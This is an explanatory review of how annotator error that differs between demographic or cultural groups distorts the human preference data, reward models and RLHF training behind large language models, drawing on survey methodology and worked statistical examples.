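# Error that varies by group in the human data used to train and align AI models

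## Human data, survey error and the ways error can differ by group

Developers build a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, in two stages. They first train it to predict text, much of it from the web. Then they adjust it using records of human judgement, including which of two answers people preferred, which answers they thought harmful, and how they said in surveys that an AI should behave. These records serve as measurements of what people want, but they contain errors because the people who supply them misread, get tired, guess and hurry. If the errors are larger for one group than for another, or run in a different direction, the model learns a more distorted version of some groups' wishes than of others'.

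Survey researchers have worked on this problem for decades, mostly for opinion polls and government statistics. In *Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data*, Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) made the general case for applying survey methods to AI. They reason that in both surveys and labelling, each answer should capture the judgement of the person who gave it, and the people who answer should represent the population that matters.

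### The human records behind a current model

An annotator is a person who labels, rates or compares items for a dataset. The basic record is a comparison, in which an annotator sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Preference data is a collection of such choices and ratings.

In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (the technical report released with the models), Anthropic describes engaging crowd workers for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing (trying to provoke bad behaviour). Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), a disclosure required by EU law, lists preference data among the training material for Claude Opus 5 and adds that the company may train on chats that users rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026)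 also lists human-preference data for the Gemini 3 Pro family. OpenAI is vaguer: its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) mentions human-generated text and data that experienced professionals helped to create, and its system card for GPT-5.6 refers to information from users, human trainers and researchers. None of the three summaries gives the number of human judgements or describes the demographics of the people who made them, so an outside auditor cannot start from these documents.

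Companies also write down the behaviour they want. Anthropic aims the later stages of training at the values in a document it calls Claude's constitution. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as a public set of rules, defaults and decision rubrics that the company trains towards and evaluates against. Written rules can also be affected by annotator error, because human answers feed into them. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed over 1,000 people in 19 countries, who ranked four candidate answers to each of a series of contested prompts. The company adopted some changes to the Spec where their views diverged from it. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) later released the criteria that participants had written and rated for each prompt, in a form that developers can use to score new answers.

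AI judges are models that rank or score answers in place of a person. To compare its survey participants with the Model Spec, OpenAI built a judge that ranked the same four answers by the Spec's rules, and participants agreed with it about 80 percent of the time. OpenAI cautioned that the judge's earlier training included data related to human preferences, which probably influenced how it interpreted the rules. Replacing annotators with an AI judge therefore still leaves human error in the process, but the error enters earlier, through the judge's training data, and is harder to see.

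### From comparisons to a reward model

The standard way to train on preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) describe its three steps in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. Annotators compare pairs of answers. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by scoring each answer. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that score highly.

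The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(a) for the score of answer a and r(b) for the score of answer b. The probability that an annotator picks a over b is

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

The chance of choosing an answer depends only on the difference between its score and the other answer's, so adding ten to every score would not change the probabilities. Equal scores give each answer a 50 percent chance, a one-point lead gives about 73 percent, and a two-point lead gives about 88 percent. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. If three in four annotators pick answer a, its lead settles near 1.1, the natural logarithm of three.

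The formula has no term for the annotator, so a hurried click counts as much as a considered one. If one group's clicks are wrong more often, the reward model is still trained on those mistakes as evidence about the answers. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, this is harmless only if people have a preference between the two answers, the task captures it, and pooling the choices of people who disagree recovers the true signal. They think these assumptions are a fair approximation when one answer is clearly better, but much less so for value-laden questions, where people may make up a preference on the spot or have none.

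### Error, bias and variance

To call a record wrong, an auditor needs something for it to be wrong about. The target value is the answer that the record was meant to capture, under a stated definition of whose judgement of what is wanted. Measurement error is the gap between the recorded answer and the target value. (Choosing the definition is hard when people really do disagree, and the next section deals with it.)

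Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, start from the classical version. Someone who watched three hours of television a day might report two hours when first asked and four when asked again. Each report is the true value plus an error. For labelling they attach the true value to the item and split the error into parts:

recorded label = true label of item j + β(j) + ρ(i) + σ(i, j, t)

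The term β is error that comes from the item, such as the ambiguous sentence "There is a bird in a cage that can talk". The term ρ is error from a stable tendency of annotator i. For example, an annotator who lacks medical knowledge may reject a true claim about vitamin D every time it comes up. The term σ is error specific to occasion t, caused by something like distraction, hunger or a noisy room. Chew and colleagues fitted their framework to a dataset in which several annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another, and found evidence of all these components. The mistakes in this dataset were not random, although many methods for cleaning labels assume that mistakes are.

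Bias is the average error, and variance is how widely the answers scatter around their own average. For the mean of n annotators with independent errors, the expected squared error is bias² + variance/n, so hiring more annotators reduces the variance term but not the bias.

Group-varying error is measurement error whose size or direction differs between groups. Statisticians call it a form of differential measurement error. Suppose annotators rate the harmfulness of an answer from 1 to 7, and the target value is 5 for everyone. Group A's ratings average 5 and group B's average 4, so the biases are 0 and −1. A pool with equal numbers of each has a mean of 4.5, and adding more annotators in the same proportions will not correct it. If the pool is four-fifths group A, the mean is 4.8, although only the mix of annotators has changed. An analyst who saw only the two group averages would wrongly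 report a one-point difference of opinion. Group-varying error can also hide a real difference. If group B's target value were 6 and its bias still −1, both groups would average 5 and appear to agree.

Groups can also differ in scatter without differing in bias. For comparisons, the natural measure of scatter is the flip rate, the probability that an annotator's recorded choice is the reverse of their actual preference. If the flip rate is 5 percent in one group and 20 percent in another, error varies by group even if neither group favours any particular kind of answer.

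### Two senses of "group"

Error can vary by the annotator's own group or by the group whose words or lives the annotator is labelling. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter cite a finding that annotators in the United States are more likely than annotators in India to see a bird in an ambiguous image. This difference is between groups of annotators, since the image does not concern any group of people. The other kind of variation could arise if equally careful annotators, none of whom speaks a certain dialect, judged whether posts in that dialect were rude. They might all make the same errors, with only the dialect's speakers affected.

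In the notation above, error that varies by the annotator's group appears as a difference between sets of people in the average of ρ or the spread of σ, and error that varies by the labelled group appears as a difference in β between sets of items. The two can also combine. Another study that Eckman, Plank and Kreuter cite found that conservative annotators were less likely to flag anti-Black language, a result that depends on both who is judging and whom the text is about. An audit therefore needs information about both the annotators' characteristics and the content of the items, because a dataset with only one can hide a large error related to the other.

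### The total survey error framework

Total survey error is a framework that survey methodologists use to classify the ways an estimate can differ from the true value. It separates errors of measurement, which affect the answers, from errors of representation, which affect whose answers are counted. Measurement errors occur when a question does not capture the intended concept (validity), when a person answers it inaccurately (response error), or when researchers introduce mistakes while handling the answers (processing error). Among errors of representation, coverage error occurs when some of the target population, the people whose judgements the data should represent, had no chance of entering the sample. Sampling error comes from selecting only some of those who could, nonresponse error from people who decline or drop out, and adjustment error from the weights that researchers apply to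 correct for these problems.

Eckman, Plank and Kreuter illustrate representation error with a health insurance survey that hands out invitations in doctors' waiting rooms. Even if every respondent answers truthfully, the survey will overestimate how many people have insurance, because people in waiting rooms are more likely to have it.

Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026) match validity, measurement error, coverage and sampling to their equivalents in labelling in *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, a set of teaching slides for survey researchers. Their mapping leaves out processing, nonresponse and adjustment, which also have equivalents.

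| Component | Counterpart in preference data | One way it could differ by group |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement: validity | Whether "more helpful" means to annotators what the developer intends | One group reads "helpful" as informative, another as emotionally supportive |
| Measurement: response error | An annotator misjudges an answer or clicks the wrong one | People reading in a second language miss a flaw that native readers catch |
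| Measurement: processing | Majority votes, filters and rewriting after collection | A majority vote erases the consistent choices of a small group |
| Representation: coverage | People who cannot enter the annotator pool | A reading test in English shuts out most speakers of other languages |
| Representation: sampling | Which members of the pool receive the tasks | A platform favours its fastest workers, who are mostly young |
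| Representation: nonresponse | Annotators who decline, quit or skip; users who never press a feedback button | People whom hateful posts target leave the task early |
| Representation: adjustment | Weights that make the pool resemble the target population | Weights for age and sex leave a religious minority underrepresented |

The right-hand column is a list of things to check, and evidence for its rows is uneven. Coverage is easy to document. OpenAI required participants in its survey to read English and acknowledged that this, with its other criteria, introduced selection bias. (How to choose and weight annotators has a section of its own.)

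Errors introduced in processing get less attention than they deserve because they arise after annotation is finished. Ghafouri and colleagues note that reward models usually learn the majority label, and developers filter out or downweight items on which people disagree a great deal. Ghafouri and colleagues also found that removing annotators with highly inconsistent answers flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 percent of prompts. Hitzig and colleagues used language-model classifiers to delete criteria that were unclear, contradictory or irrelevant, then made a short version of the dataset with at most four compatible, highly rated criteria per prompt. They acknowledge that the short version often reflects the dominant perspectives in the pool. The deletion step could also introduce error, because if a classifier labeled second-language prose "unclear" more often, it would disproportionately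 remove those writers' values.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) adapts the total survey error framework to AI judges and applies it to 141 safety test items. Differences between the three judges accounted for 43.8 percent of the variance in scores, and the way those differences varied by item accounted for another 16.7 percent. Prompt wording accounted for less than half a percent. These figures measure only consistency, so they would not reveal a human bias that all three judges had learned.

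### How an annotator arrives at an answer

The standard account of response error, from Roger Tourangeau and other survey psychologists, divides answering into comprehension, retrieval, judgement and reporting. (Eckman, Plank and Kreuter call the last two integration and mapping.) For example, an annotator might compare two answers to a user who wants to stop taking an antidepressant. She has to understand both answers and decide what "more helpful" means. She then recalls what she knows about such drugs, weighs it against what she has read and forms a view. Finally, she fits that view to the buttons on the screen, perhaps softening it if the honest choice would reveal something private. People can go back a step, and error can enter at any step.

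The steps help explain error that varies by group because each suggests a different cause and therefore a different fix. Trouble with comprehension suggests a problem with language or wording, and clearer instructions may help. Trouble with retrieval suggests missing knowledge, which rewording won't supply. If one group distrusts the platform and edits its answers, the error occurs at the reporting step, and privacy protection is the more promising fix.

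All this takes effort, and many people satisfice, which means they give an acceptable answer without doing the full work, for example by choosing the first option that seems reasonable. Eye-tracking studies show respondents leaving some options unread in select-all-that-apply questions, and shortcuts become more common as questionnaires get longer. Jon Krosnick, who developed the theory in 1991, tied satisficing to the difficulty of the task and to the respondent's ability and motivation. Any of these can vary by group. Comparing the same two long English answers is harder for someone who learned English at school, and someone who depends on piece-rate pay has more reason to hurry. In preference data, shortcuts can favour particular kinds of answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists among the common errors preferring longer answers because they look more helpful and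 preferring fluent answers that are wrong. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that working conditions also distort labels systematically, by altering the annotator's state. If so, a group that works the longest shifts would acquire a bias unrelated to its members' values.

The evidence that survey theory transfers to labelling is so far encouraging but thin. Christoph Kern and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned annotators to different screen layouts for the same tweets. As survey researchers would expect, people reported more hate speech and more offensive language when the two questions were on separate screens. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter report that, across the five layouts tested, the rate of offensive-language labels ranged from 52 to 59 percent and that of hate-speech labels from 27 to 34 percent. Some survey researchers fear that a "don't know"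 button encourages laziness, but when experimenters offered one to half of their annotators, fewer than three percent of them chose it. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter explicitly present much of what they propose as hypothesis. The layout results are also averages over all annotators, so they don't show whether layout affects some groups more than others.

### Where labelling departs from a survey

In a survey, a person answers many different questions once each, while in a labelling task an annotator answers nearly the same question hundreds of times, often until they choose to stop. Boredom and order effects can therefore build up more than in a survey. In one experiment, annotators became less likely to flag tweets as the session went on. A few people who keep going much longer than the rest can also end up supplying much of the data. But repetition also helps auditors, because several hundred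 answers from one annotator show that person's habits far better than a single questionnaire could.

Survey respondents mostly describe themselves, whereas annotators mostly judge something outside themselves, such as a photograph, a post or a chatbot's answer. This makes the group being labelled a separate concern from the group doing the labelling. It also means that some labels have a right answer that does not depend on the annotator. Preference comparisons fall in between, because judging which answer is better involves both checkable facts and taste.

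Surveys and model training differ most in their goals. Pollsters estimate a quantity for a population, such as the share of adults without insurance, while model developers want to learn a pattern that predicts labels for new items. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter conclude that the labels on any single item need not mirror the population, as long as the dataset as a whole reflects the population's views. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter put the typical number of annotators per item at about three, which is too few to mirror a population.

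Which errors are harmful also depends on whether the goal is prediction. *Connecting Algorithmic Fairness to Quality Dimensions in Machine Learning in Official Statistics* (2024) recommends that when prediction is the main goal, the errors in training data should resemble those in the data the model will be used on. This makes sense for a statistical office that sorts free-text job descriptions into occupations, because future descriptions will contain typing mistakes too. The recommendation does not suit reward models, because developers want the answer an annotator would have chosen if she had understood both answers and had time to think. A reward model can predict annotators' held-out choices very accurately and still get that answer wrong, because those choices contain the same errors as the training data.

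## Deciding what counts as error and what counts as disagreement

An audit starts by stating the target value, because a gap between two groups' ratings is an error only relative to an answer that the ratings should have matched. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the quantity people care about, which nobody observes directly, from the recorded proxy that a model learns to predict. Ratings of "toxicity" or "harm" are proxies, and so is a hospital bill, which can record exactly what a patient's care cost but be a poor measure of how much care the patient needed. The paper cites a case in which a poor choice of proxy led to racial disparities in access to health resources.

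### Three choices of target value

Suppose most annotators in group A rate a joke about immigrants' accents as harmful, while most in group B rate it as harmless. An auditor could define the target value in three ways.

Under shared truth, each item has one correct label for everybody. This suits questions such as whether an answer gives the right dose of a drug. For the joke, it means that the two groups cannot both be right, and the auditor needs some authority, such as an expert panel or a consensus, to determine which one is wrong.

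Under individual truth, the target is the label that each annotator would give after reading carefully and thinking it over. Both groups can then be right, but errors are still possible. If an annotator in group B missed a slur in the punchline and would change her label on noticing it, her original label is an error, even though most of her group agrees with it.

When the developer has written a rule, the target label is the one that follows from applying it correctly, regardless of the annotator's own opinion of the joke.

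| Target value | "Harmful" from group A | "Harmless" from group B |
|---|---|---|
| Shared truth, where an expert panel finds the joke harmless | Error | Correct |
| Individual truth, where everyone stands by their answer on reflection | Correct | Correct |
| A written rule against demeaning people for their national origin, which the joke does | Correct | Error |

Individual truth is usually the sensible target for preference data meant to capture what users want. For safety labels that enforce a policy, the target should be the written rule, and for checkable facts it should be shared truth. A single comparison can involve all three, and then it is better to split it into separate questions than to pick one target for the whole record.

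Many datasets have no stated target for their labels, so the wording of the question determines by accident what they measure. Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *Just a strange pic*, asked 637 annotators how harmful they found each of a set of AI-generated images, and how harmful other people would find it. Annotators consistently gave higher ratings for harm to others, and the size of the difference varied between demographic groups. A developer who asked some groups one question and the rest the other would therefore create a gap between groups. Wang and colleagues also found that the task's guidelines influenced which images annotators flagged and the moral reasons they gave. An annotator asked for her own view after reading a list of harm categories may well report a mixture of her view and the list.

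### Splitting disagreement into its parts

The model of labelling error by Chew and colleagues, in its basic version, assumes shared truth: each item j has a single true label, μ(j). To allow for individual truth, they let the true label vary from one annotator to the next:

μ(i, j) = μ(j) + δ(i, j)

Here μ(j) is the population's shared reading of item j, and δ(i, j) is annotator i's stable departure from it. For example, two annotators may disagree about whether "You're being ridiculous" is offensive, and each may give the same answer when asked again. The recorded label depends on this personal truth and on the same three sources of error as before: item difficulty β, stable annotator tendency ρ and momentary noise σ.

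δ and ρ are hard to tell apart because both are stable. Suppose two annotators rate a sarcastic remark inoffensive, one because she doesn't notice the sarcasm (ρ) and the other because she notices it but doesn't mind it (δ). Their recorded ratings are identical, but only the first annotator would change hers if someone pointed out the sarcasm.

Chew and colleagues tested their model on a sentence-inference dataset of 500 items. Four annotators labelled the items and explained their labels in writing. Two months later, the same four judged, blind, whether each label and its explanation made sense together. To measure error against a shared truth, the researchers treated the label with the most approvals as correct. To measure error against an individual truth, they counted an error whenever an annotator rejected her own earlier label and explanation. They then estimated how much the tendency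 to err varied between annotators and between items.

| | Shared truth | Individual truth |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation between annotators | 0.30 | 1.19 |
| Standard deviation between items | 0.74 | 0.05 |
| Odds of error on an ambiguous item, relative to other items | About 9 times | About 0.7 times |

The standard deviations are in log-odds, so they are easier to interpret as error rates. Under shared truth, a typical annotator errs on about 18 percent of typical items, and one a standard deviation more error-prone errs on about 23 percent. Under individual truth, the corresponding figures are 7 and 21 percent. Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truth describes this task better, and that people differ in stable ways and stand by their answers to ambiguous items even when others disagree.

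The contrast between 0.30 and 1.19 is weaker evidence for this than it looks. The first number concerns departures from a consensus, while the second concerns annotators rejecting their own reasoning. A further analysis of who approved whose labels found that annotators differed greatly in how readily they approved labels (a standard deviation of 1.08) but hardly at all in how often their own labels were approved (0.13). This suggests that much of the 1.19 may reflect how strict each annotator was on rereading, since all of them judged their own work in the individual-truth test. The data also contain no true repeats of the labelling. The shared-truth model treats two ways of scoring the same label as two trials, so its estimate of variation between trials is little guide to momentary noise.

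The study also has only four annotators. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) cites a rule of thumb that fewer than about six members is too few to estimate this kind of spread precisely. Even if we knew all four annotators' tendencies perfectly, and assuming a bell-shaped spread, the 95 percent interval around 0.30 would run from about 0.17 to 1.1, and the interval around 1.19 from about 0.7 to 4.4. The study can support claims about these 500 items and these four people, but four people are too few to show how much annotators in general vary, and far too few to compare groups.

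### Different causes that leave the same data

A quantity is not identified when different values of it would produce exactly the same data, however much data one collects. Preference and reporting have this problem. Suppose 70 percent of the recorded choices in group B favour a cautious answer over a blunt one, against 90 percent in group A. Group B may really like the cautious answer less, or its members may agree with group A and misreport more often. It is also possible that many of them don't care and click at random. All three explanations fit:

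| What is true of group B | Recorded choices for the cautious answer | Annotators who contradict themselves on a repeat | Annotators who would pick "no preference" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% prefer the cautious answer and nobody misreports | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| 90% prefer it, and the flip rate is 25% | 70% | 37.5% | 0% |
| 50% prefer it, 10% prefer the blunt one and 40% have no preference and guess | 70% | 20% | 40% |

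*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that when data are anonymous and annotators must choose one of two answers, researchers can recover only the average preference. Unless the choice is unanimous, they cannot tell how much of the disagreement is stable or how many people had no preference. An even split could come from people choosing at random, from two equal camps with firm preferences, or from people who like both answers equally.

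The right-hand columns of the table give two measurements that help separate error from disagreement. Asking the same annotator the same question twice shows how much of the disagreement is stable, and offering a "no preference" button shows how many people are guessing. In all three cases above, two different members of group B would disagree 42 percent of the time. Subtracting the rate at which annotators contradict themselves leaves 42 points of stable disagreement in the first case, 4.5 in the second and 22 in the third. Saravanan and colleagues show that this subtraction works in general, and that an auditor needs both repeated questions and the "no preference" button for a complete assessment.

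The method assumes that annotators judge the comparison afresh the second time. If they remember their first answer and copy it, noise will look like real preference, so the repeat needs to come after a delay. The method also assumes that annotators with no preference choose each response equally often, but they may choose the longer one. Saravanan and colleagues tested the method only on simulated data, with 512 ordinary labels for each comparison. Real datasets tend to have about three, so an auditor would have to pool many comparisons within each group.

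The more serious limit is that asking annotators the same question again shows whether their answers are stable, but not whether those answers are preferences or mistakes. An annotator who always misunderstands the word "harmful", or always softens her answers because she distrusts the platform, will contradict herself no more often than someone with firm opinions.

### Hidden types, and why a third option helps

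Many datasets don't record which group an annotator belongs to, and the division that matters may be one nobody thought to ask about. Researchers then try to infer hidden types of annotator from their choices. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) proves that a single binary comparison from each person cannot reveal these types, even with infinitely many people.

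In their proof, each person scores an answer by a weighted sum of its features, and half the population has exactly the opposite weights to the other half. If one half prefers answer a to answer b with probability p, the other half prefers it with probability 1 − p, so the average is 50 percent for every pair of answers, whatever the weights are. Two strongly opposed camps therefore produce the same data as two mildly opposed ones, or as a population with no preferences.

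Asking people to pick the best of three answers can distinguish two opposed camps from an indifferent population when comparisons between pairs cannot. Suppose the answers are long, medium and short, and half of people love length while the other half hate it. Every pair splits evenly, as it would if everyone were indifferent. But if each step up in length raises an answer's score by three points in one camp and lowers it by three in the other, people choose the medium answer from all three only about 5 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time in an indifferent population. Chidambaram and colleagues show that, under their linear scoring model, a single choice among three from each person is enough to recover the whole distribution of types, provided that the answers vary enough in their features and that the answers people see are unrelated to their type.

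Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, reach the same conclusion with a different model of choice. Asking people to pick the best of three answers can show how their liking for one answer correlates with their liking for another, which pairwise comparisons cannot. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) adds that when people differ, anonymous preferences do not determine even the population's average reward.

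Annotators who each make many varied comparisons are an exception, because their weights can be inferred from their own records. But the number of comparisons required grows with the number of features, and a realistic reward model has a great many. Adding a third option has also helped only modestly so far. In a simulation by Chidambaram and colleagues with two opposed personalities, moving from two options to three raised accuracy from 52 to 58 percent for one and from 55 to 58 percent for the other. Models given the true types reached about 76 and 77 percent.

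A recovered type is a pattern of answering that does not necessarily reflect shared values. If a fifth of annotators consistently misread the instructions in the same way, they will show up as a type too.

### Checking against known answers and asking for reasons

To catch stable mistakes, an auditor needs evidence from outside the ratings, such as validated items, whose target value the auditor already knows. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) used a version of this in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*. Annotators checked whether each dilemma in a large set tested a particular statement about behaviour, and the researchers deliberately paired a sample of 100 dilemmas with the wrong statements. The annotators rejected 87 percent of these pairs, compared with 8 percent of the ordinary ones, and the mismatched pairs they accepted turned out to make sense by chance.

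Running such a check separately for each group would give a direct estimate of how their error rates differ, if two assumptions hold. The known answers must be right for every group, which is plausible for facts and written rules but much less so for taste. People must also make mistakes on contested items at about the same rate as on the validated ones.

The other source is the annotators' own reasons. In the study by Wang and colleagues, annotators left 5,372 comments on 1,000 prompt-image pairs. One image shows a sleeping man covered in red paint, and 28 annotators marked it as violent. One commenter described "a man covered in blood". Another noticed from the description that it was paint, but still thought some people would find the image violent. Both reasons support the same label, but only the first rests on a misreading, and even that depends on the target value. If the label should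 capture how the image strikes someone who hasn't seen the description, the first commenter is right.

Voluntary comments give an incomplete picture of why groups differ. Annotators commented on about 17 percent of the items they rated, and a third of the annotators never commented. Interviewing a random sample from each group would cost more but give a fairer account.

### How far ratings vary with culture and demographics

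Saakyan and colleagues provide the broadest evidence that annotators' backgrounds help predict their ratings. They searched 1,062 candidate records and found only eight safety datasets that reported both the demographics and the geographic origins of their annotators. They assigned annotators to cultural zones, which are groups of countries with similar answers to the World Values Survey, and fitted regressions that allowed for differences between individual annotators and items. Age, gender and (where recorded) ethnicity together improved the prediction of ratings in six of the eight datasets. Adding cultural zone to these demographics also improved prediction in six of the eight.

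Adding cultural zone reduced the unexplained variance between annotators by only 4.6 percent on average. Much of that comes from one dataset, where the reduction was 18.5 percent. Annotators from each culture rated different images in that dataset, so differences between images may be mixed in with differences between people. Without that dataset, the average falls to 2.7 percent. Most of the variation is therefore between people of the same background, but a small share of variance can still reflect a noticeable gap between groups. If two groups of equal size accounted for 2.7 percent of the variance between annotators, their averages would be about a third of a standard deviation apart.

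Differences can be much larger on single items. Saakyan and colleagues divided countries into four quadrants, by whether their values are more traditional or secular and whether they emphasize survival or self-expression more. Items that exactly one quadrant would probably consider unsafe made up 11 to 14 percent of the four large datasets that allowed the comparison. One such item was a comment scolding the Roman Catholic Church. All five annotators from the traditional, self-expressive quadrant rated it harmful, and none of the eight from the secular, self-expressive quadrant did.

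The count depends on the threshold, and a stricter one cuts it to about 3 percent. A quadrant needed only three votes on an item to be included. When only two quadrants qualified, two votes out of three in one and none out of three in the other were enough to flag the item, so some of these cases are probably due to chance.

Taubenfeld and colleagues found very little difference between groups of annotators. Their 550 annotators made about 23,000 choices between two courses of action in everyday dilemmas, such as whether a manager should admit to being afraid of layoffs. Annotators from England, the United States and elsewhere all chose the more empathetic action 42 percent of the time. Women chose it 41 percent of the time and men 43 percent. The youngest age group chose it slightly more often, 47 percent of the time, compared with 41 or 42 percent for the older groups.

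These figures are averages over many dilemmas, so opposite differences on particular dilemmas could cancel out. But cancellation can't fully explain the contrast with Saakyan and colleagues, whose regressions also measure average shifts. The range of countries and the subject matter are more likely reasons. Most of Taubenfeld and colleagues' annotators lived in the United States or the United Kingdom, and their dilemmas were about tact and self-control, whereas most of the safety datasets covered hate speech, stereotypes and other harms.

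Neither result shows how much error there is, because differences in bias can create a gap between groups or hide one, as in the earlier example of harmfulness ratings. The five annotators who objected to the comment about the Church may hold a different value, or they may have understood "harmful" differently (a failure of measurement invariance, covered in its own section). Group differences are still useful for deciding where to spend money on repeats, validated items and interviews.

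### The pluralist objection

Some researchers distrust the term "error". They argue that annotators often read the same item in different but equally defensible ways, and that calling the less common reading an error silences the people who hold it. Wang and colleagues criticise most safety tasks for still treating disagreement as noise, and argue that annotators should help define what safety means. Chidambaram and colleagues warn that standard training already tends towards majority opinion and may marginalise minority perspectives.

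This objection succeeds against a consensus definition of truth. Suppose a group makes up a fifth of the annotators and sincerely disagrees with everyone else about a certain kind of joke. If the majority label is the target value, the group's error rate on those jokes is 100 percent and the majority's is zero. The rates differ only because the group is a minority, and a developer who "corrects" the labels will delete the group's opinion from the data.

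Auditors still have reason to look for error, because uncorrected error also erases minority views. In the example of the cautious answer, a flip rate of 25 percent made a preference held by 90 percent of a group look like one held by 70 percent. Leaving those flips uncorrected out of respect for diversity would misrepresent the group.

Stable disagreement doesn't always reflect a difference in values. Chew and colleagues are sympathetic to the pluralist view, but they point out that two annotators may consistently agree because they share a shortcut, such as giving too much weight to words that appear in both sentences, or because they learned from the same training examples. Experts may also agree more with each other than with novices. Chew and colleagues therefore present their method as offering evidence of genuine variation in interpretation, not proof. Saravanan and colleagues also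 decline to treat all lasting disagreement as meaningful pluralism.

A defensible audit therefore sets the target value in writing before anyone calculates error rates by group, and never uses the majority's answer as the target on a question of values. When the target is individual truth, only answers that annotators would themselves take back count as errors. That standard is hard to apply to people who have no settled view, and a later section covers the range from such non-attitudes to genuine preferences. Using a written rule as the target avoids this difficulty, but pluralists can still object to how the rule was written, because annotators can apply it perfectly and still leave out a minority's values if nobody from that minority had a say in writing it.

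## How unequal error changes what a reward model learns

Under individual truth, a reward model can rank two responses in the wrong order even when the errors in recorded choices are completely random, as long as one group makes more errors than another. The flip rate is enough to show how this happens.

### Flips shrink a group's weight

Let p be the share of a group that really prefers response X to response Y, and let e be the group's flip rate. A recorded vote for X comes either from someone who prefers X and records it correctly, or from someone who prefers Y and records the reverse:

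recorded rate = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + p(1 − 2e)

Subtracting one half from both sides gives the group's margin:

recorded rate − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½)

Flipped labels pull a group's measured preference rate towards 50 percent. A flip rate of 20 percent removes 40 percent of the margin (the rate's distance from 50 percent), the same effect as replacing 40 percent of the group's labels with coin tosses. In a pool of several groups, a group with share w, flip rate e and true preference rate p contributes w(1 − 2e)(p − ½) to the total margin, so its effective weight is w(1 − 2e).

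Suppose group A is 60 percent of the pool and 40 percent of its members prefer X. Group B is the other 40 percent, and 70 percent of its members prefer X. The true pooled rate is 0.6 × 0.40 + 0.4 × 0.70 = 0.52, so X should get the higher score.

| Who makes errors (flip rate 0.20) | Recorded rate in A | Recorded rate in B | Pooled rate | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.520 | X |
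| Only B | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.488 | Y |
| Both groups | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.512 | X |
| Only A | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.544 | X |

When only B makes errors, the ranking reverses. B still supplies 40 percent of the labels, but its effective weight is 0.24 against A's 0.60, or about 29 percent of the total. The ranking reverses once B's flip rate passes 12.5 percent. A check of the pool's composition would not reveal the problem, and reweighting and recruitment change w but not e. When both groups have the same flip rate, they lose the same fraction of their margins, and X stays narrowly ahead.

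More data of the same kind makes the wrong answer more certain. If each comparison comes from a random member of the pool and only group B makes errors, 1,000 comparisons give the wrong answer, Y, a majority about 77 percent of the time, and 10,000 do so about 99 percent of the time. Equal error is easier to deal with. If both groups have a flip rate of 20 percent, the pooled margin shrinks to 0.6 of its true size, and a developer can make up for that by collecting about 2.8 times as many comparisons (1/0.6²).

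The derivation assumes that everyone has a preference, that fewer than half of each group's votes flip, and that within each group, votes for X flip as often as votes for Y. It also assumes that the reward model can fit the pooled rate for this pair exactly. Real reward models score responses by their features, so what they learn from one pair affects their scores for similar responses. This can reduce the effect of an error confined to one pair. But if B's members generally favour indirect phrasing, for example, their flipped votes will weaken the reward for indirect phrasing wherever it occurs.

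### Policy training enlarges small gaps

A pooled rate of 0.488 is close to a tie, and a reward model will score the two responses almost equally. The next step, training the language model against those scores, turns the small gap into a large difference in behaviour. Developers usually maximise the expected score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is a coefficient λ multiplied by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the solution to this problem:

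new probability ∝ starting probability × exp(score / λ)

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between the two scores is the log-odds of the pooled rate, which is 0.080 for a rate of 0.52 and −0.048 for 0.488. Suppose the starting model produces X and Y equally often and λ is 0.1. Dividing the gaps by λ gives 0.80 and −0.48, so X makes up about 69 percent of outputs if the data are free of error and 38 percent if they include B's flips. A difference of about three points in the recorded rate becomes a difference of 31 points in the model's outputs. With λ at 0.02, the shares would be 98 and 8 percent. Direct preference optimization, a popular method that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model, is designed to reach the same solution and has the same problem.

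Some developers skip this training and instead sample several answers and keep the one with the highest score. The size of the gap then has no effect, only which answer scores higher. If each of four samples is equally likely to be X or Y, X is kept 94 percent of the time when it scores higher, since it is missing only if all four are Y, and 6 percent of the time when it scores lower.

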